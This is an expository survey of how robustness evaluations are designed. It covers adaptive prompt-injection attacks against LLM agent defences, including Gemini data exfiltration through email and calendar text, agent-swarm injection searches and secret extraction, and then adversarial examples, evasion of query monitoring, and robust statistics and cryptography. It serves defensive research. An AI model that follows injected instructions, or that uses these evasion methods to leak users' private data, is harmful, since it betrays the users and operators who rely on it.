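Nasr and colleagues tested each defence separately, chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it, and generally kept its designers' own benchmark, so the rates for different defences, such as StruQ and MELON, can't be used to rank them. They write that their attacks also beat several detectors combined, but give no figures for this.

They assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence worked, not how much computing it took to break. They accept that security can rest on computation, as in cryptography, where breaking a cipher would take more computing than anyone has. But they argue that a defence doesn't have that kind of security if a rented cluster of processors can beat it in 24 hours. Most of these defences would do little to deter even attackers who couldn't manage a day's computing, since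 the median successful search on Gemini took between 14 and 46 queries, compared with 13 with no defence.

The choice of defences matters more, because the 12 failures aren't evidence about systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues left those systems out because an attack on them was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

The designers of the 12 defences don't seem to have published a rebuttal. Two designers of SecAlign, MetaSecAlign's predecessor, have since co-written a paper on prompt injection that accepts the results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports the same pattern on a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Static attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time.

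### Google's tests of Gemini

Google ran similar tests on its own models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the attacker plants text in an email or calendar entry to make Gemini send out a secret from its conversation with the user, such as a passport number. The attacker can't see the conversation, so the same text must work on many conversations that weren't used to design it.

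Shi and colleagues first optimised attacks against an undefended Gemini 2.0 and then tested them with one of eight defences switched on, which is a zero-knowledge test. Next they optimised the attacks with the defence running. Across three attack methods and eight defences, these adaptive attacks did at least as well as the originals in 16 of 24 comparisons. They did worse in the other eight, although an informed attacker could have reused the original text. Shi and colleagues suspect that something like gradient masking explains the worse results.

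Google trained Gemini 2.5 on large numbers of successful attacks. A set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks built for Gemini 2.0 had succeeded 92% of the time on that model, but succeeded 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Google then optimised new attacks against Gemini 2.5 and measured how often the best text from each attack method extracted a passport number.

| Attack | What it sees | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
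|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Final output only | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | Probability of success | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Probability of success | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The 18% and the 94.6% come from different tasks, and the second is for a single best text, so the gap isn't due only to adapting the attacks. Shi and colleagues still write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

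The table is also better evidence about the effect of access than the contest, because all three methods faced the same model and the same tasks. TAP had the least access and did best every time. It uses a language model to rewrite the injection in ordinary language, whereas Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that raise the probability of success. The training stopped the random-token attacks almost completely, but it barely helped against rewritten injections in the calendar task, which used a tool that the training had left out.

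One simple defence, a warning after the untrusted text telling the model not to reveal private information, did fairly well. It held TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 in the calendar task, and to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But it provides much less than general resistance to injections. It would also hinder users who wanted to share private information, and Shi and colleagues think it may be overfitted to attacks that need only one tool call.

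In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that injections copied from a large human contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. They built 100 new scenarios in which the attacker must trigger a specific tool call unrelated to the user's request. The calls are mostly harmless, so a model can't resist just by recognising dangerous actions. Sixteen AI agents share notes as they search for an injection that works, with up to 320 attempts per scenario.

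When any of three smaller Gemini models ran these agents, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 with the full budget. All four attackers had the same access and tools, so a hierarchy based on knowledge would put them on one level. An evaluator with only the three smaller models would have reported perfect security after 150 attempts. Extra information also helped, since one smaller attacker went from no successes to eight when it could read the target's reasoning.

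These tests ran without the separate defences that Google places around Gemini. The results suggest that people may no longer be the best attackers. Kurakin and colleagues think human testing of Gemini models may be close to its limit, but their automated attack still finds prompt injections that work.

### A filter on the output

The studies so far mostly test whether a model can resist persuasion. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, also tested a defence that doesn't depend on the model's resistance. They hid three secrets, such as an access token, in Gemini 2.5 Pro's instructions. An attacking language model tried to extract them with ten prompts per round, building on the prompts that had worked best. The researchers tested nine configurations, one of them undefended, with more than 20,000 attacks in all.

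In short campaigns of 25 rounds, most of the defences looked strong. In longer ones, every single defence that relied on the model or on screening its input gave way. Screening the input lasted 39 rounds, and a version of Prompt Sandwiching lasted longest, at 277. The exceptions were an output filter and a combination of defences that included it. The filter is ordinary program code that blocks any response containing text from the secret instructions. It had no recorded leaks in six campaigns of 500 rounds. (The paper gives the total as 15,000 attacks, but six campaigns of that length would make 30,000.)

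This is weaker evidence than it appears. The program that scored the attacks looked for leaks in nearly the same way as the filter, by searching the response for exact pieces of the secret text. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a response that spelled out a secret letter by letter, or encoded it, could pass the filter and still count as no leak. The attack also used this score to select what to try next, so nothing steered it towards encoded leaks. The zero shows that the filter blocks exact copies, which was already clear from its code.

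"Only output filtering held" also depends on what counts as a leak. With the filter removed, the combination of all the other defences leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the worst leak scored 0.10. One whole secret scores 0.30, so none of the three got out. The leaks must have been the chatbot's name or fragments of its instructions. (Swept AI, the company behind most of this work, sells testing of this kind.)

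### A proved limit on what the agent may do

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, separates what a system can prove from what it can only measure. Each input gets a trust level according to where it came from. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. Anything derived from several inputs gets the lowest of their levels:

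$$r(v)=\min\{r(u_1),\dots,r(u_k)\}.$$

A program outside the model takes the task from the highest-ranked source. It allows an action only if the inputs that control the action rank above a fixed threshold. An input's wording never affects its rank, so labelling text on a web page as an operator message can't raise its rank.

Because there are only a few trust levels, Shkolnikov could check the rules exhaustively. Across 8,729 combinations of inputs, no untrusted input changed the task or authorised an action. The result extends to longer chains because taking a minimum can never raise the trust level. It assumes that the labels are correct and that nobody has tampered with the program or the part that carries out actions.

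The proof doesn't cover what the model writes. To protect the text, the system asks the model to strip commands out of untrusted material and keep the facts, then marks each passage with its trust level. On a fixed set of attacks, this raised the share of injections resisted from 27% to 94%. Against attacks that another language model adapted to the defence, the share was 87% (26 of 30 scenarios, with a 95% interval from 70% to 95%). The test is too small to show whether adapting the attacks made any difference. The attacker was also allowed only ten queries per scenario, far fewer than the 800 that Nasr and colleagues allowed.

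The proof rules out unauthorised actions, but an injection can still change what the system writes. In one failure, an injection made the system write a haiku instead of summarising the relationship between two characters. The proof still held because no unauthorised action followed. Under the current rules, an injection could also corrupt a summary that the operator had asked the system to email to someone, because the operator authorised the email and the proof doesn't require its contents to be true.

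### What the surviving defences share

The output filter and the authority rules both work outside the model. They apply fixed checks to something they can inspect completely, either the characters in a response or the source of a request, so a clever argument has no effect on them. The defences that failed had to recognise malicious text or get a model to ignore it, and nobody can list all the ways to phrase an instruction.

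Their guarantees are also much narrower than MetaSecAlign's aim, which was a model that wouldn't follow injected instructions at all. The output filter guarantees only that certain strings won't leave the system, and the authority rules guarantee only that untrusted sources won't authorise actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) finds similar limits in a wider group of defences that control an agent's actions from outside. These don't stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary, and they fail if untrusted text gets a trusted label, for instance when a user pastes it into a request. The paper introducing CaMeL, one of the best known of these defences, showed that attackers can also leak information through side channels, such as whether the program stops with an error.

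Most of the evidence for this group still comes from static benchmarks, as it did for the 12 defences that failed. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test on one of them, Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes and updates the rules, so the adapted attack was designed to make that model loosen them. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adapted attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the standard one, and Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge this. They used one hand-written template on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent also cut the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

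The hardest cases for this approach are tasks in which untrusted text is supposed to cause an action, such as adding any meeting proposed in an email to the calendar. If the rules forbid such actions, the agent can't complete the task. Some systems ask the user to approve the action, but an attacker can try to fool the user, who may also have stopped reading approval requests closely.

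## Attackers that cannot be ranked against each other

Two attackers are easy to rank if the only difference is that one knows more, but real attackers usually differ in several ways at once. One spammer might send a filter thousands of test messages but know nothing about its training. Another might have a copy of the training data but no way to test a message before sending it. Each can run attacks that the other can't, so neither ranks above the other. Some of Fenaux and Kerschbaum's diagrams branch for the same reason.

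When neither attacker's set of attacks contains the other's, a result against one implies nothing about the other. The attackers can even change places from one defence to the next. For attackers 1 and 2 there may be defences $d$ and $d'$ with

$$V_1(d)<V_2(d)\quad\text{and}\quad V_1(d')>V_2(d'),$$

where $V$ is again the success rate of an attacker's best attack. In that case, nobody can say which attacker is stronger without first naming the defence.

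### Small changes everywhere or large changes in a few places

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared attackers who may change an image in different ways. An $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to each value in the image, while an $\ell_1$ limit caps the sum of all the changes. On CIFAR-10, they set the caps at 4 brightness levels per value for $\ell_\infty$ and 2,000 levels in total for $\ell_1$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by 4 levels takes 12,288 levels, far more than the $\ell_1$ limit allows. But the $\ell_1$ attacker can change seven values from fully dark to fully bright, which the $\ell_\infty$ limit forbids.

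They adversarially trained one network against each kind of attack, and a third against whichever of the two did more damage to each training image. The table gives each network's accuracy. In the last column, the attacker may use either kind of attack on each image.

| Network trained against | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ attacks | $\ell_1$ attacks | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
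| $\ell_1$ attacks | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The $\ell_1$ attacker does far more damage to the network in the top row, but the $\ell_\infty$ attacker does more damage to the one below it.

One network trained on MNIST digits resisted an $\ell_\infty$ attacker but not an $\ell_1$ attacker. Its training attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its first layer developed filters that react strongly only to pixels brighter than 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are completely black, so the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can't make them bright enough to set off the filters, and accuracy stayed at 91.1%. An $\ell_1$ attacker whose changes can total 10 across the image can push about 30 pixels past the threshold, which cut accuracy to 12.1%. The filters also mask gradients, because their output doesn't change until a pixel crosses the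 threshold. One gradient-based $\ell_1$ attack left 66.9% accuracy, while an attack that used only the network's predicted labels left 15.0%.

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that for some tasks no classifier can resist both attackers. In their example, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature, $x_0$, usually equals $y$. Each of $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. If $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the sum of the weak features has mean $300y$ and standard deviation 100, so its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time.

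An attacker who may change every feature by $2\eta$, or 0.06, can make all the weak features look as they would for the opposite label, but can hardly move $x_0$. An attacker who may make changes totalling 2 can reverse $x_0$, but can shift the sum by only 2 out of about 300. Now take an input with label $+1$ after the $\ell_\infty$ attack. Its strong feature indicates $+1$ and its weak features indicate $-1$. An input with label $-1$ looks exactly the same after the $\ell_1$ attack. Any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other, so

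$$\text{accuracy under }\ell_\infty+\text{accuracy under }\ell_1\le 1.$$

The average is at most 50%, which a classifier could match by always answering $+1$.

Training against both attacks works better on photographs. The CIFAR-10 network trained this way did reasonably well against each, although it was 5.3 points behind the network trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 3.7 points behind the one trained only against $\ell_1$ attacks.

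### Does failing a laboratory test mean failing in practice?

Carlini and colleagues regard a model's failure against slight pixel changes as near-certain evidence that it would fail against realistic attackers. This follows if the realistic attacker can make every change that the laboratory attacker can. Someone who uploads an edited image file usually can, apart from rounding, but other realistic attackers can't. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. Its accuracy was 0% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, which changes each pixel slightly. Its average accuracy over the two kinds of attack was 41.3%, so its accuracy under rotations and shifts must have been about 83%. Someone who can only tilt a photograph in front of a camera would usually fail to fool this network, even though the $\ell_\infty$ attack succeeded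 on every image.

Carlini and colleagues themselves note that attackers in some fields, such as malware, may not control a model's input features directly. Their claim seems right for attackers who can edit the input freely, but too strong for other attackers.

### Access to the model or access to similar data

Suya and colleagues describe two black-box attackers who are hard to compare. A malware author may be unable to query the victim's malware detector but have plenty of similar files for training a substitute. Someone who owns a device with an encrypted model inside can query the model without limit but may know nothing about its training data.

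The owner of the device gets feedback from the actual target, but a defender can make that feedback less useful by hiding the model's scores. According to Suya and colleagues, attacks that see all the scores almost always make the model give a chosen wrong label within 10,000 queries, while the best attack that sees only labels succeeds 20% of the time. Hiding the scores does not hinder the malware author, who sends a single finished file and needs a substitute model that resembles the target. *Guessing Smart* (2018) warns that transfer attacks can fail completely if a defender finds a way to reduce transfer. Whether queries or data are more useful to an attacker therefore depends on what the defender has done.

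An attacker with both substitute models and access to the target's scores can do much better than an attacker with only one of them. Square Attack normally uses only the target's scores. In a comparison that overturned a claim made for a newer attack, Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four substitute models that the newer attack used. They built an adversarial example for each image on the substitutes, sent it to the target, and ran Square Attack only on the images for which this failed.

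| Attack | Uses substitutes | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF (the newer attack) | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Substitutes, then Square Attack | Yes | 100% | 117 |

If each image that the transfer attack missed needed the usual 2,317 queries, the transfer attack must have succeeded on the first try for about 95% of images. Querying the model then succeeded on the rest.

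Some combinations of attacker advantages are missing from the literature. Suya and colleagues collected 164 attacks, and none assumes an attacker with a large amount of data that only partly resembles the target's training data. They consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, since anyone can download millions of images but few can get a company's private training set. An evaluator who ran all 164 attacks would still not have tested a defense against this attacker.

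### Counting the queries that get an attacker banned

Attackers with the same access may still differ in how much computation they can do. When Suya and colleagues ran transfer attacks for 100 steps each, SMI-FGSM performed slightly better than MIDI-FGSM. When they instead gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of images, MIDI-FGSM performed better because it runs nearly twice as fast.

Researchers usually measure query attacks by the total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for a system such as a social network's filter for sexual images. Uploading a harmless picture costs almost nothing, but each picture that the filter flags brings the attacker closer to losing the account. They therefore write the cost of an attack as

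$$Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $Q$ is a number of queries and $c$ a price per query.

This did not change the ranking of existing attacks, because those that needed fewer queries in total also got fewer flagged. At least half of every attack's queries were flagged. But Debenedetti and colleagues found that they could reduce the number of flagged queries by making more unflagged ones. Many attacks repeatedly look for the point on a line between two images at which the label changes. Suppose the line has 10,000 steps. A binary search keeps halving the interval and needs about 14 queries, of which about seven get flagged. An attacker can instead start from the unflagged end and move one step at a time, which may take thousands of queries but gets only one flagged. As a compromise, the attacker can move 100 steps at a time until a query gets flagged,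 then go back and search the last 100 steps one by one. This takes at most about 200 queries, two of them flagged.

The table shows what this did to attacks on an ImageNet classifier. It gives the median number of queries needed to find a change of a given size. (The total for the redesigned attack comes from the 352-fold increase in unflagged queries that they report.)

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
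|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| Stealthy OPT (redesigned) | About 1.7 million | 686 |

OPT needs the most total queries of the four original attacks, but a redesigned version makes fewer flagged queries than any of them. OPT uses 98% of its queries for searches along a line, which are easy to redesign. HopSkipJump uses 93% of its queries to check single points close to where the label changes, and about half of these get flagged whatever the attacker does.

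An attacker limited to 2,000 queries, flagged or not, could typically run HopSkipJump but not Stealthy OPT. An attacker who can make millions of queries but have only 700 flagged could run Stealthy OPT but not HopSkipJump. On these figures, Stealthy OPT is the better choice only if one flagged query is as bad for the attacker as at least 6,000 unflagged ones. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that this ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so even for those sites it isn't clear which attack an attacker should choose.

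The trade was much better for RayS, an attack that limits the largest change to any pixel value. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the original RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. The redesigned version needed 311, with 79 flagged. If a site restricts an account after seven violations, the attacker needs 12 accounts instead of 25. The detector was still much harder to fool than the laboratory models, requiring noticeable changes of around 32 brightness levels, compared with 8 in the laboratory. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that this is because a real service accepts only whole brightness levels, while the attack normally relies on finer steps.

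Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that unflagged queries also matter when there are many of them. If the social network X suspends an account after ten violations, 100 flagged queries use up 10 accounts. But a million unflagged ones, at X's limit of 2,400 posts a day, use up about 400 if the attacker opens a new account each time it reaches the limit. Their own search takes into account the relative weight of the two kinds of query. If a flagged query is given $c$ times the weight of an unflagged one, the search tests a point $1/(c+1)$ of the way along the remaining interval, starting from the unflagged end. With $c=1$ this is a binary search, and as $c$ grows it approaches a step-by-step search.

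They also report that two unmodified attacks seem to swap ranks. On one of two networks, HopSkipJump found smaller changes than a rival called GeoDA when each flagged query counted as two ordinary queries against the budget (2.24 against 2.80), but much larger ones when it counted as 1,000 (23.72 against 10.80). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the total budgets also differed. With about half of all queries flagged, the attacks could make around 6,700 queries in the first setting but only 500 in the second, and GeoDA may do better with few queries. On the other network, GeoDA did better in both settings.

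### Defences that monitor queries

Some defences look for signs of an attack in progress, but a transfer attack needs no test queries, so they have nothing to flag until the finished image arrives. Most query attacks have to send many nearly identical images, because they work by comparing the model's answers to slightly different versions of one picture. The defence in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) records each account's queries and bans the account if those queries are too similar. Attackers can open more accounts, so a later defence called Blacklight compares each query with those from every account. It turns each image into a set of short codes and refuses to answer if too many of them match those of an earlier image.

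Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested Blacklight and three similar defences. None of six standard query attacks got past Blacklight. They then adapted the attacks to infer from each refusal which queries the defence treats as similar, and to choose later queries accordingly. For every combination of defence and dataset, at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. They estimated that the extra queries cost between $1 and $18. These attackers don't know in advance which defence is running, or whether there is one, so a ranking by prior knowledge would place them near the bottom, even though they can learn what they need from the refusals.

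An attacker with a good copy of the model can make thousands of queries to the copy, where the defender can't see them, and send the target one finished image. *Stateful Detection* acknowledges that its defence can't stop such an attacker, and *Blacklight* (2020) leaves substitute models to other defences. The defence usually suggested is ensemble adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples built on other networks. According to *Stateful Detection*, this helps against transferred examples but not against query attacks, which monitoring does hinder.

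A perfect-knowledge attacker has the best possible copy of the target, so an ordinary white-box test would show that monitoring adds no protection against that attacker, but not whether it would stop one who can only query the target. Monitoring might also matter to an attacker who has to build the copy by querying the target. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that building a copy takes flagged queries too, although they didn't measure how many.

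*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers and defenders that both adapt. The attacks that Feng and colleagues designed depend on seeing refusals. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built a defence that can return misleading answers instead, and report that it fully withstood those attacks. They also used reinforcement learning to train attackers that adjust their own settings in response to the target's behaviour, and these got past Blacklight without relying on refusals. They conclude that monitoring is a necessary addition to robust training, but that adaptive attackers will inevitably get past it unless the defence adapts as well. Their attackers can only query the target and see its labels, so a defence that withstood them could still fail against an attacker who has a copy of the target model.

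### Testing several attackers, or one who has every advantage

An evaluator can start by listing the attackers that a defence might face and crossing out any whose attacks another on the list could also run. Those left are the maximal attackers, and the defence needs a separate test against each. For a monitored model, these might be an attacker with many queries and no data, and one with a good copy but only one attempt.

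The alternative is to define an attacker who has the advantages of all the others. Security against this attacker implies security against everyone on the list, but the definition needs care to make the attacker strong enough. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, the network trained against both kinds of change kept 61.1% accuracy against an attacker who could choose either kind for each image, slightly less than against each kind alone. A stronger attacker can mix the two on the same image, using a share $\beta$ of one budget and $1-\beta$ of the other.

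Mixing doesn't help against a linear classifier if both limits are of the $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_1$ sort. Suppose the whole of one budget would lower the correct label's lead by $a$, and the whole of the other by $b$. Then a mixture lowers it by at most

$$\beta a+(1-\beta)b\le\max(a,b).$$

On the CIFAR-10 network, mixing the two lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, which Tramèr and Boneh regard as consistent with the argument. The argument does not apply to rotations, which move an image's features instead of adding to them. For networks trained against both $\ell_\infty$ changes and rotations, mixing cut accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

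A combined attacker may be much stronger than anyone the defender will meet. Monitoring fails against an attacker who can query the model and also has a perfect copy of it, but it may still be useful to a company that has kept its model private. A single test against the combined attacker would miss this benefit, which separate tests would show.

Testing a defense against each attacker separately can also miss attacks that combine both methods. *Stateful Detection* proposes using monitoring and ensemble adversarial training together, so that each covers the attacker that the other can't stop. Such a system might do well against a transfer attack alone and a query attack alone, but still do badly against someone who tries transferred examples first and then makes queries only for the images that resisted them. To find out, an evaluator would have to start from substitute models, as Suya and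 colleagues did, and then continue with queries adapted to the monitoring, as Feng and colleagues did.

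## Proofs that carry security from a weaker attacker to a stronger one

A defence that is secure against one attacker is not necessarily secure against a stronger one. But for a few ways of changing a defence, there is a proof that if the original withstands a weaker attacker, the changed version withstands a stronger one. The clearest examples come from robust statistics, cryptography and image classification.

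### Running an algorithm on a random part of its data

In robust statistics, a sample-oblivious adversary must decide how to corrupt the data before anyone draws the sample, while a sample-adaptive adversary sees the drawn points first. Suppose an algorithm $A$ takes $n$ data points and works against the sample-oblivious adversary. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Blanc and Valiant prove that a simple change makes it work against the sample-adaptive one too. The designer collects a larger sample of $m$ points, which the adversary may inspect and corrupt, and then runs $A$ on $n$ points picked from it at random. It is enough to take

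$$m=O\!\left(\frac{n^4(\ln d)^2}{\varepsilon^4}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the loss of security that the designer will accept. The guarantee covers any yes/no test of the algorithm's output, such as whether an estimate is badly wrong. The highest probability of a "yes" that the sample-adaptive adversary can force from the new version is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest that the sample-oblivious adversary can force from $A$. For example, if the sample-oblivious adversary can make $A$ fail at most 5% of the time and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the sample-adaptive adversary can make the new version fail at most 15% of the time.

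Here, $d$ is the maximum number of values a single data point could have after the adversary acts. If the adversary can only delete points, $d$ is 2, because each point is either kept or deleted. If the adversary can replace a point with anything, $d$ is the number of possible data points.

The $O$ hides a constant that Blanc and Valiant don't work out. With the constant set to 1, the formula gives these sample sizes:

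| Points the algorithm uses ($n$) | Possible values per point ($d$) | Loss of security ($\varepsilon$) | Points to collect ($m$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 77,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 48 million |
| 10 | 1 million | 0.1 | 19 billion |
| 100 | 2 | 0.1 | 480 billion |

Few people would collect 48 million points to use ten of them, so the theorem mainly shows what is possible in principle. The required sample grows only as a power of $n$, and if $A$ is fast then so is the new version. Blanc and Valiant also suggest trying subsampling when nobody knows which kind of adversary to expect. That may be good advice, but the formula guarantees very little at ordinary sample sizes.

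### Why subsampling works

An example adapted from one of their proofs shows what the larger sample achieves. A bag contains either 4,000 different items or a million, and an algorithm has to find out which. It draws 200 items uniformly at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and looks for a repeat. It finds one over 99% of the time if the bag has 4,000 items, but only 2% of the time if it has a million.

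A sample-oblivious adversary who can remove half of the data has to do so by removing half of the distribution before any samples are drawn. Removing half of the million items raises the chance of a repeat only from 2% to 4%, and no removal can make repeats rarer among the 4,000, so the algorithm still works.

A sample-adaptive adversary looks at 400 draws and deletes 200. If the bag holds 4,000 items, about 40 of those draws will share an item with another draw. The adversary deletes these and 160 others, so the algorithm receives 200 draws with no repeats, as it usually would if the bag held a million items.

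Suppose the algorithm instead collects a million draws and picks 200 at random after the adversary has deleted half. The remaining 500,000 draws come from at most 4,000 items, so the adversary can't get rid of the repeats, and the 200 will contain one over 99% of the time. With a million items in the bag, the adversary can raise the chance of a repeat to about 8% at most. (The theorem's formula would ask for nearly 8 trillion draws here, because it has to cover every possible algorithm.)

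The general proof has to deal with the fact that a sample-oblivious adversary cannot always imitate a sample-adaptive one with a single distribution. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses and the adversary may change half of them. A sample-adaptive adversary can turn over every coin showing the rarer face, so that the sample is all heads half of the time and all tails the other half. A sample-oblivious adversary cannot imitate this with a single distribution, because independent draws from a distribution that produces both heads and tails would sometimes differ. But it can imitate this exactly if it first tosses a coin to decide whether to replace the distribution with "always heads" or "always tails".

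Blanc and Valiant prove that, after subsampling, every sample-adaptive corruption is within $\varepsilon$ of a random choice among sample-oblivious ones. A random choice can't do more damage on average than the most damaging option, so an algorithm that withstands every option also withstands the random choice. In the main step of the proof, they imagine revealing a small random part of the corrupted sample. Given that part, a few other points picked at random are almost independent of each other, as they would be if the adversary had been sample-oblivious.

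### What it is worth to hide the data

If sample-oblivious adversaries are weaker, then keeping training data secret is a partial defence against data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to that data. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, give this as one reason to compare the two adversaries. For many tasks, such as estimating the mean of normally distributed data, secrecy reduces the number of samples needed by at most a constant factor, but they found the first task for which the reduction is larger.

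In that task, each data point is a list of $k$ numbers with random normal noise of variance 1. The algorithm has to decide whether the true means are all zero or form a vector of length at least $\alpha$, after an adversary has corrupted a fraction $\eta$ of the points. When $k$ is very large, the number of samples required grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

$$\frac{k\eta^3}{\alpha^4}\ \text{(sample-oblivious)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{k\eta^2}{\alpha^4}\ \text{(sample-adaptive)}.$$

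The ratio is $1/\eta$, so when the adversary corrupts 1% of the points, the task needs roughly 100 times as many samples if the adversary sees the data first.

This advantage may not be available in practice, because their algorithm for the sample-oblivious case takes exponential time. They also give a fast algorithm that withstands the sample-adaptive adversary with nearly the smallest possible number of samples, and strong evidence that no fast algorithm can use fewer, even against the sample-oblivious adversary. If so, a defender with ordinary computers would gain almost nothing by hiding the data, at least for this task.

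The gap is wider for the bag of items. If the bag may hold up to $N$ items, estimating their number takes about $\sqrt N$ draws against a sample-oblivious adversary who deletes half, but about $N$ against a sample-adaptive one. Going from the weaker adversary to the stronger can therefore require squaring the sample size, so a better theorem might lower the power of $n$ from 4, but not below 2.

The equivalence fails completely if a data point can have infinitely many values, because $d$ is then infinite and the formula gives no finite sample size. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) proved in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* that it fails for a family of distributions from an earlier paper. A learner can approximately identify a member of the family from a finite sample even if a sample-oblivious adversary adds points, but if a sample-adaptive adversary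 adds them, no sample is large enough for any learner to keep its error within a fixed multiple of the share of added points. Lechner and colleagues call the problem "somewhat contrived", and data on a computer always have finite precision. But the required sample size grows with that precision. If each data point consists of ten 32-bit numbers, $d$ is $2^{320}$, and the formula requires about 5 trillion points instead of the 48 million in the table.

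*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) uses the theorem in a proof about learning rules that add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Against a sample-oblivious adversary, the samples are independent, so it is easy to turn a learner that succeeds only some of the time into a reliable one. The usual method doesn't directly apply against a sample-adaptive adversary, because the samples are no longer independent. The paper therefore handles the sample-oblivious case and relies on Blanc and Valiant's theorem for the sample-adaptive one.

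### From no decryptions to all but one

In public-key encryption, anyone can use a public key to turn a message into a ciphertext, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) ranks attackers on such schemes by the decryptions they can obtain. A chosen-plaintext attacker can encrypt any message but gets no decryptions. A chosen-ciphertext attacker can also submit ciphertexts and have them decrypted. In the non-adaptive version of this attack, that access ends before the attacker sees the target ciphertext. In the adaptive version, it continues afterwards, and the attacker may submit any ciphertext except the target.

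The test of security is a guessing game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them picked at random, and guesses which one was encrypted. The scheme is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can guess correctly noticeably more than 50% of the time.

Bellare and colleagues accept that it looks artificial to let an attacker have every ciphertext decrypted except the one under attack, but they say much the same situation arises when two computers use encryption to agree on a session key.

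A scheme can be secure against the chosen-plaintext attacker and useless against the adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacker. Take any scheme that is secure against the former and attach one random bit to the end of every ciphertext, which the recipient ignores. The extra bit contains no information about the message, so a chosen-plaintext attacker gains nothing from it. But an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacker can flip the bit. The result is a different ciphertext, so the rules allow the attacker to submit it, and the answer is the target message. The attacker now wins the game every time. (Bellare and colleagues mention this scheme in a remark, as a simple case of a ciphertext that an attacker can alter in a controlled way.)

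Another of their constructions, which fails even more badly, adds a random string $u$ to the public key and a second random string $v$ to the private key. A specially marked ciphertext containing $u$ decrypts to $v$, and one containing $v$ decrypts to the original private key, so an attacker who gets two decryptions can read everything. The scheme is still as secure as before against chosen-plaintext attackers, because they get no decryptions and so have no way to learn $v$.

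Nobody would deploy either of these schemes, but real schemes have had the same weakness. Bellare and colleagues note that Bleichenbacher showed the popular encryption scheme RSA PKCS #1 to be insecure even against non-adaptive chosen-ciphertext attackers.

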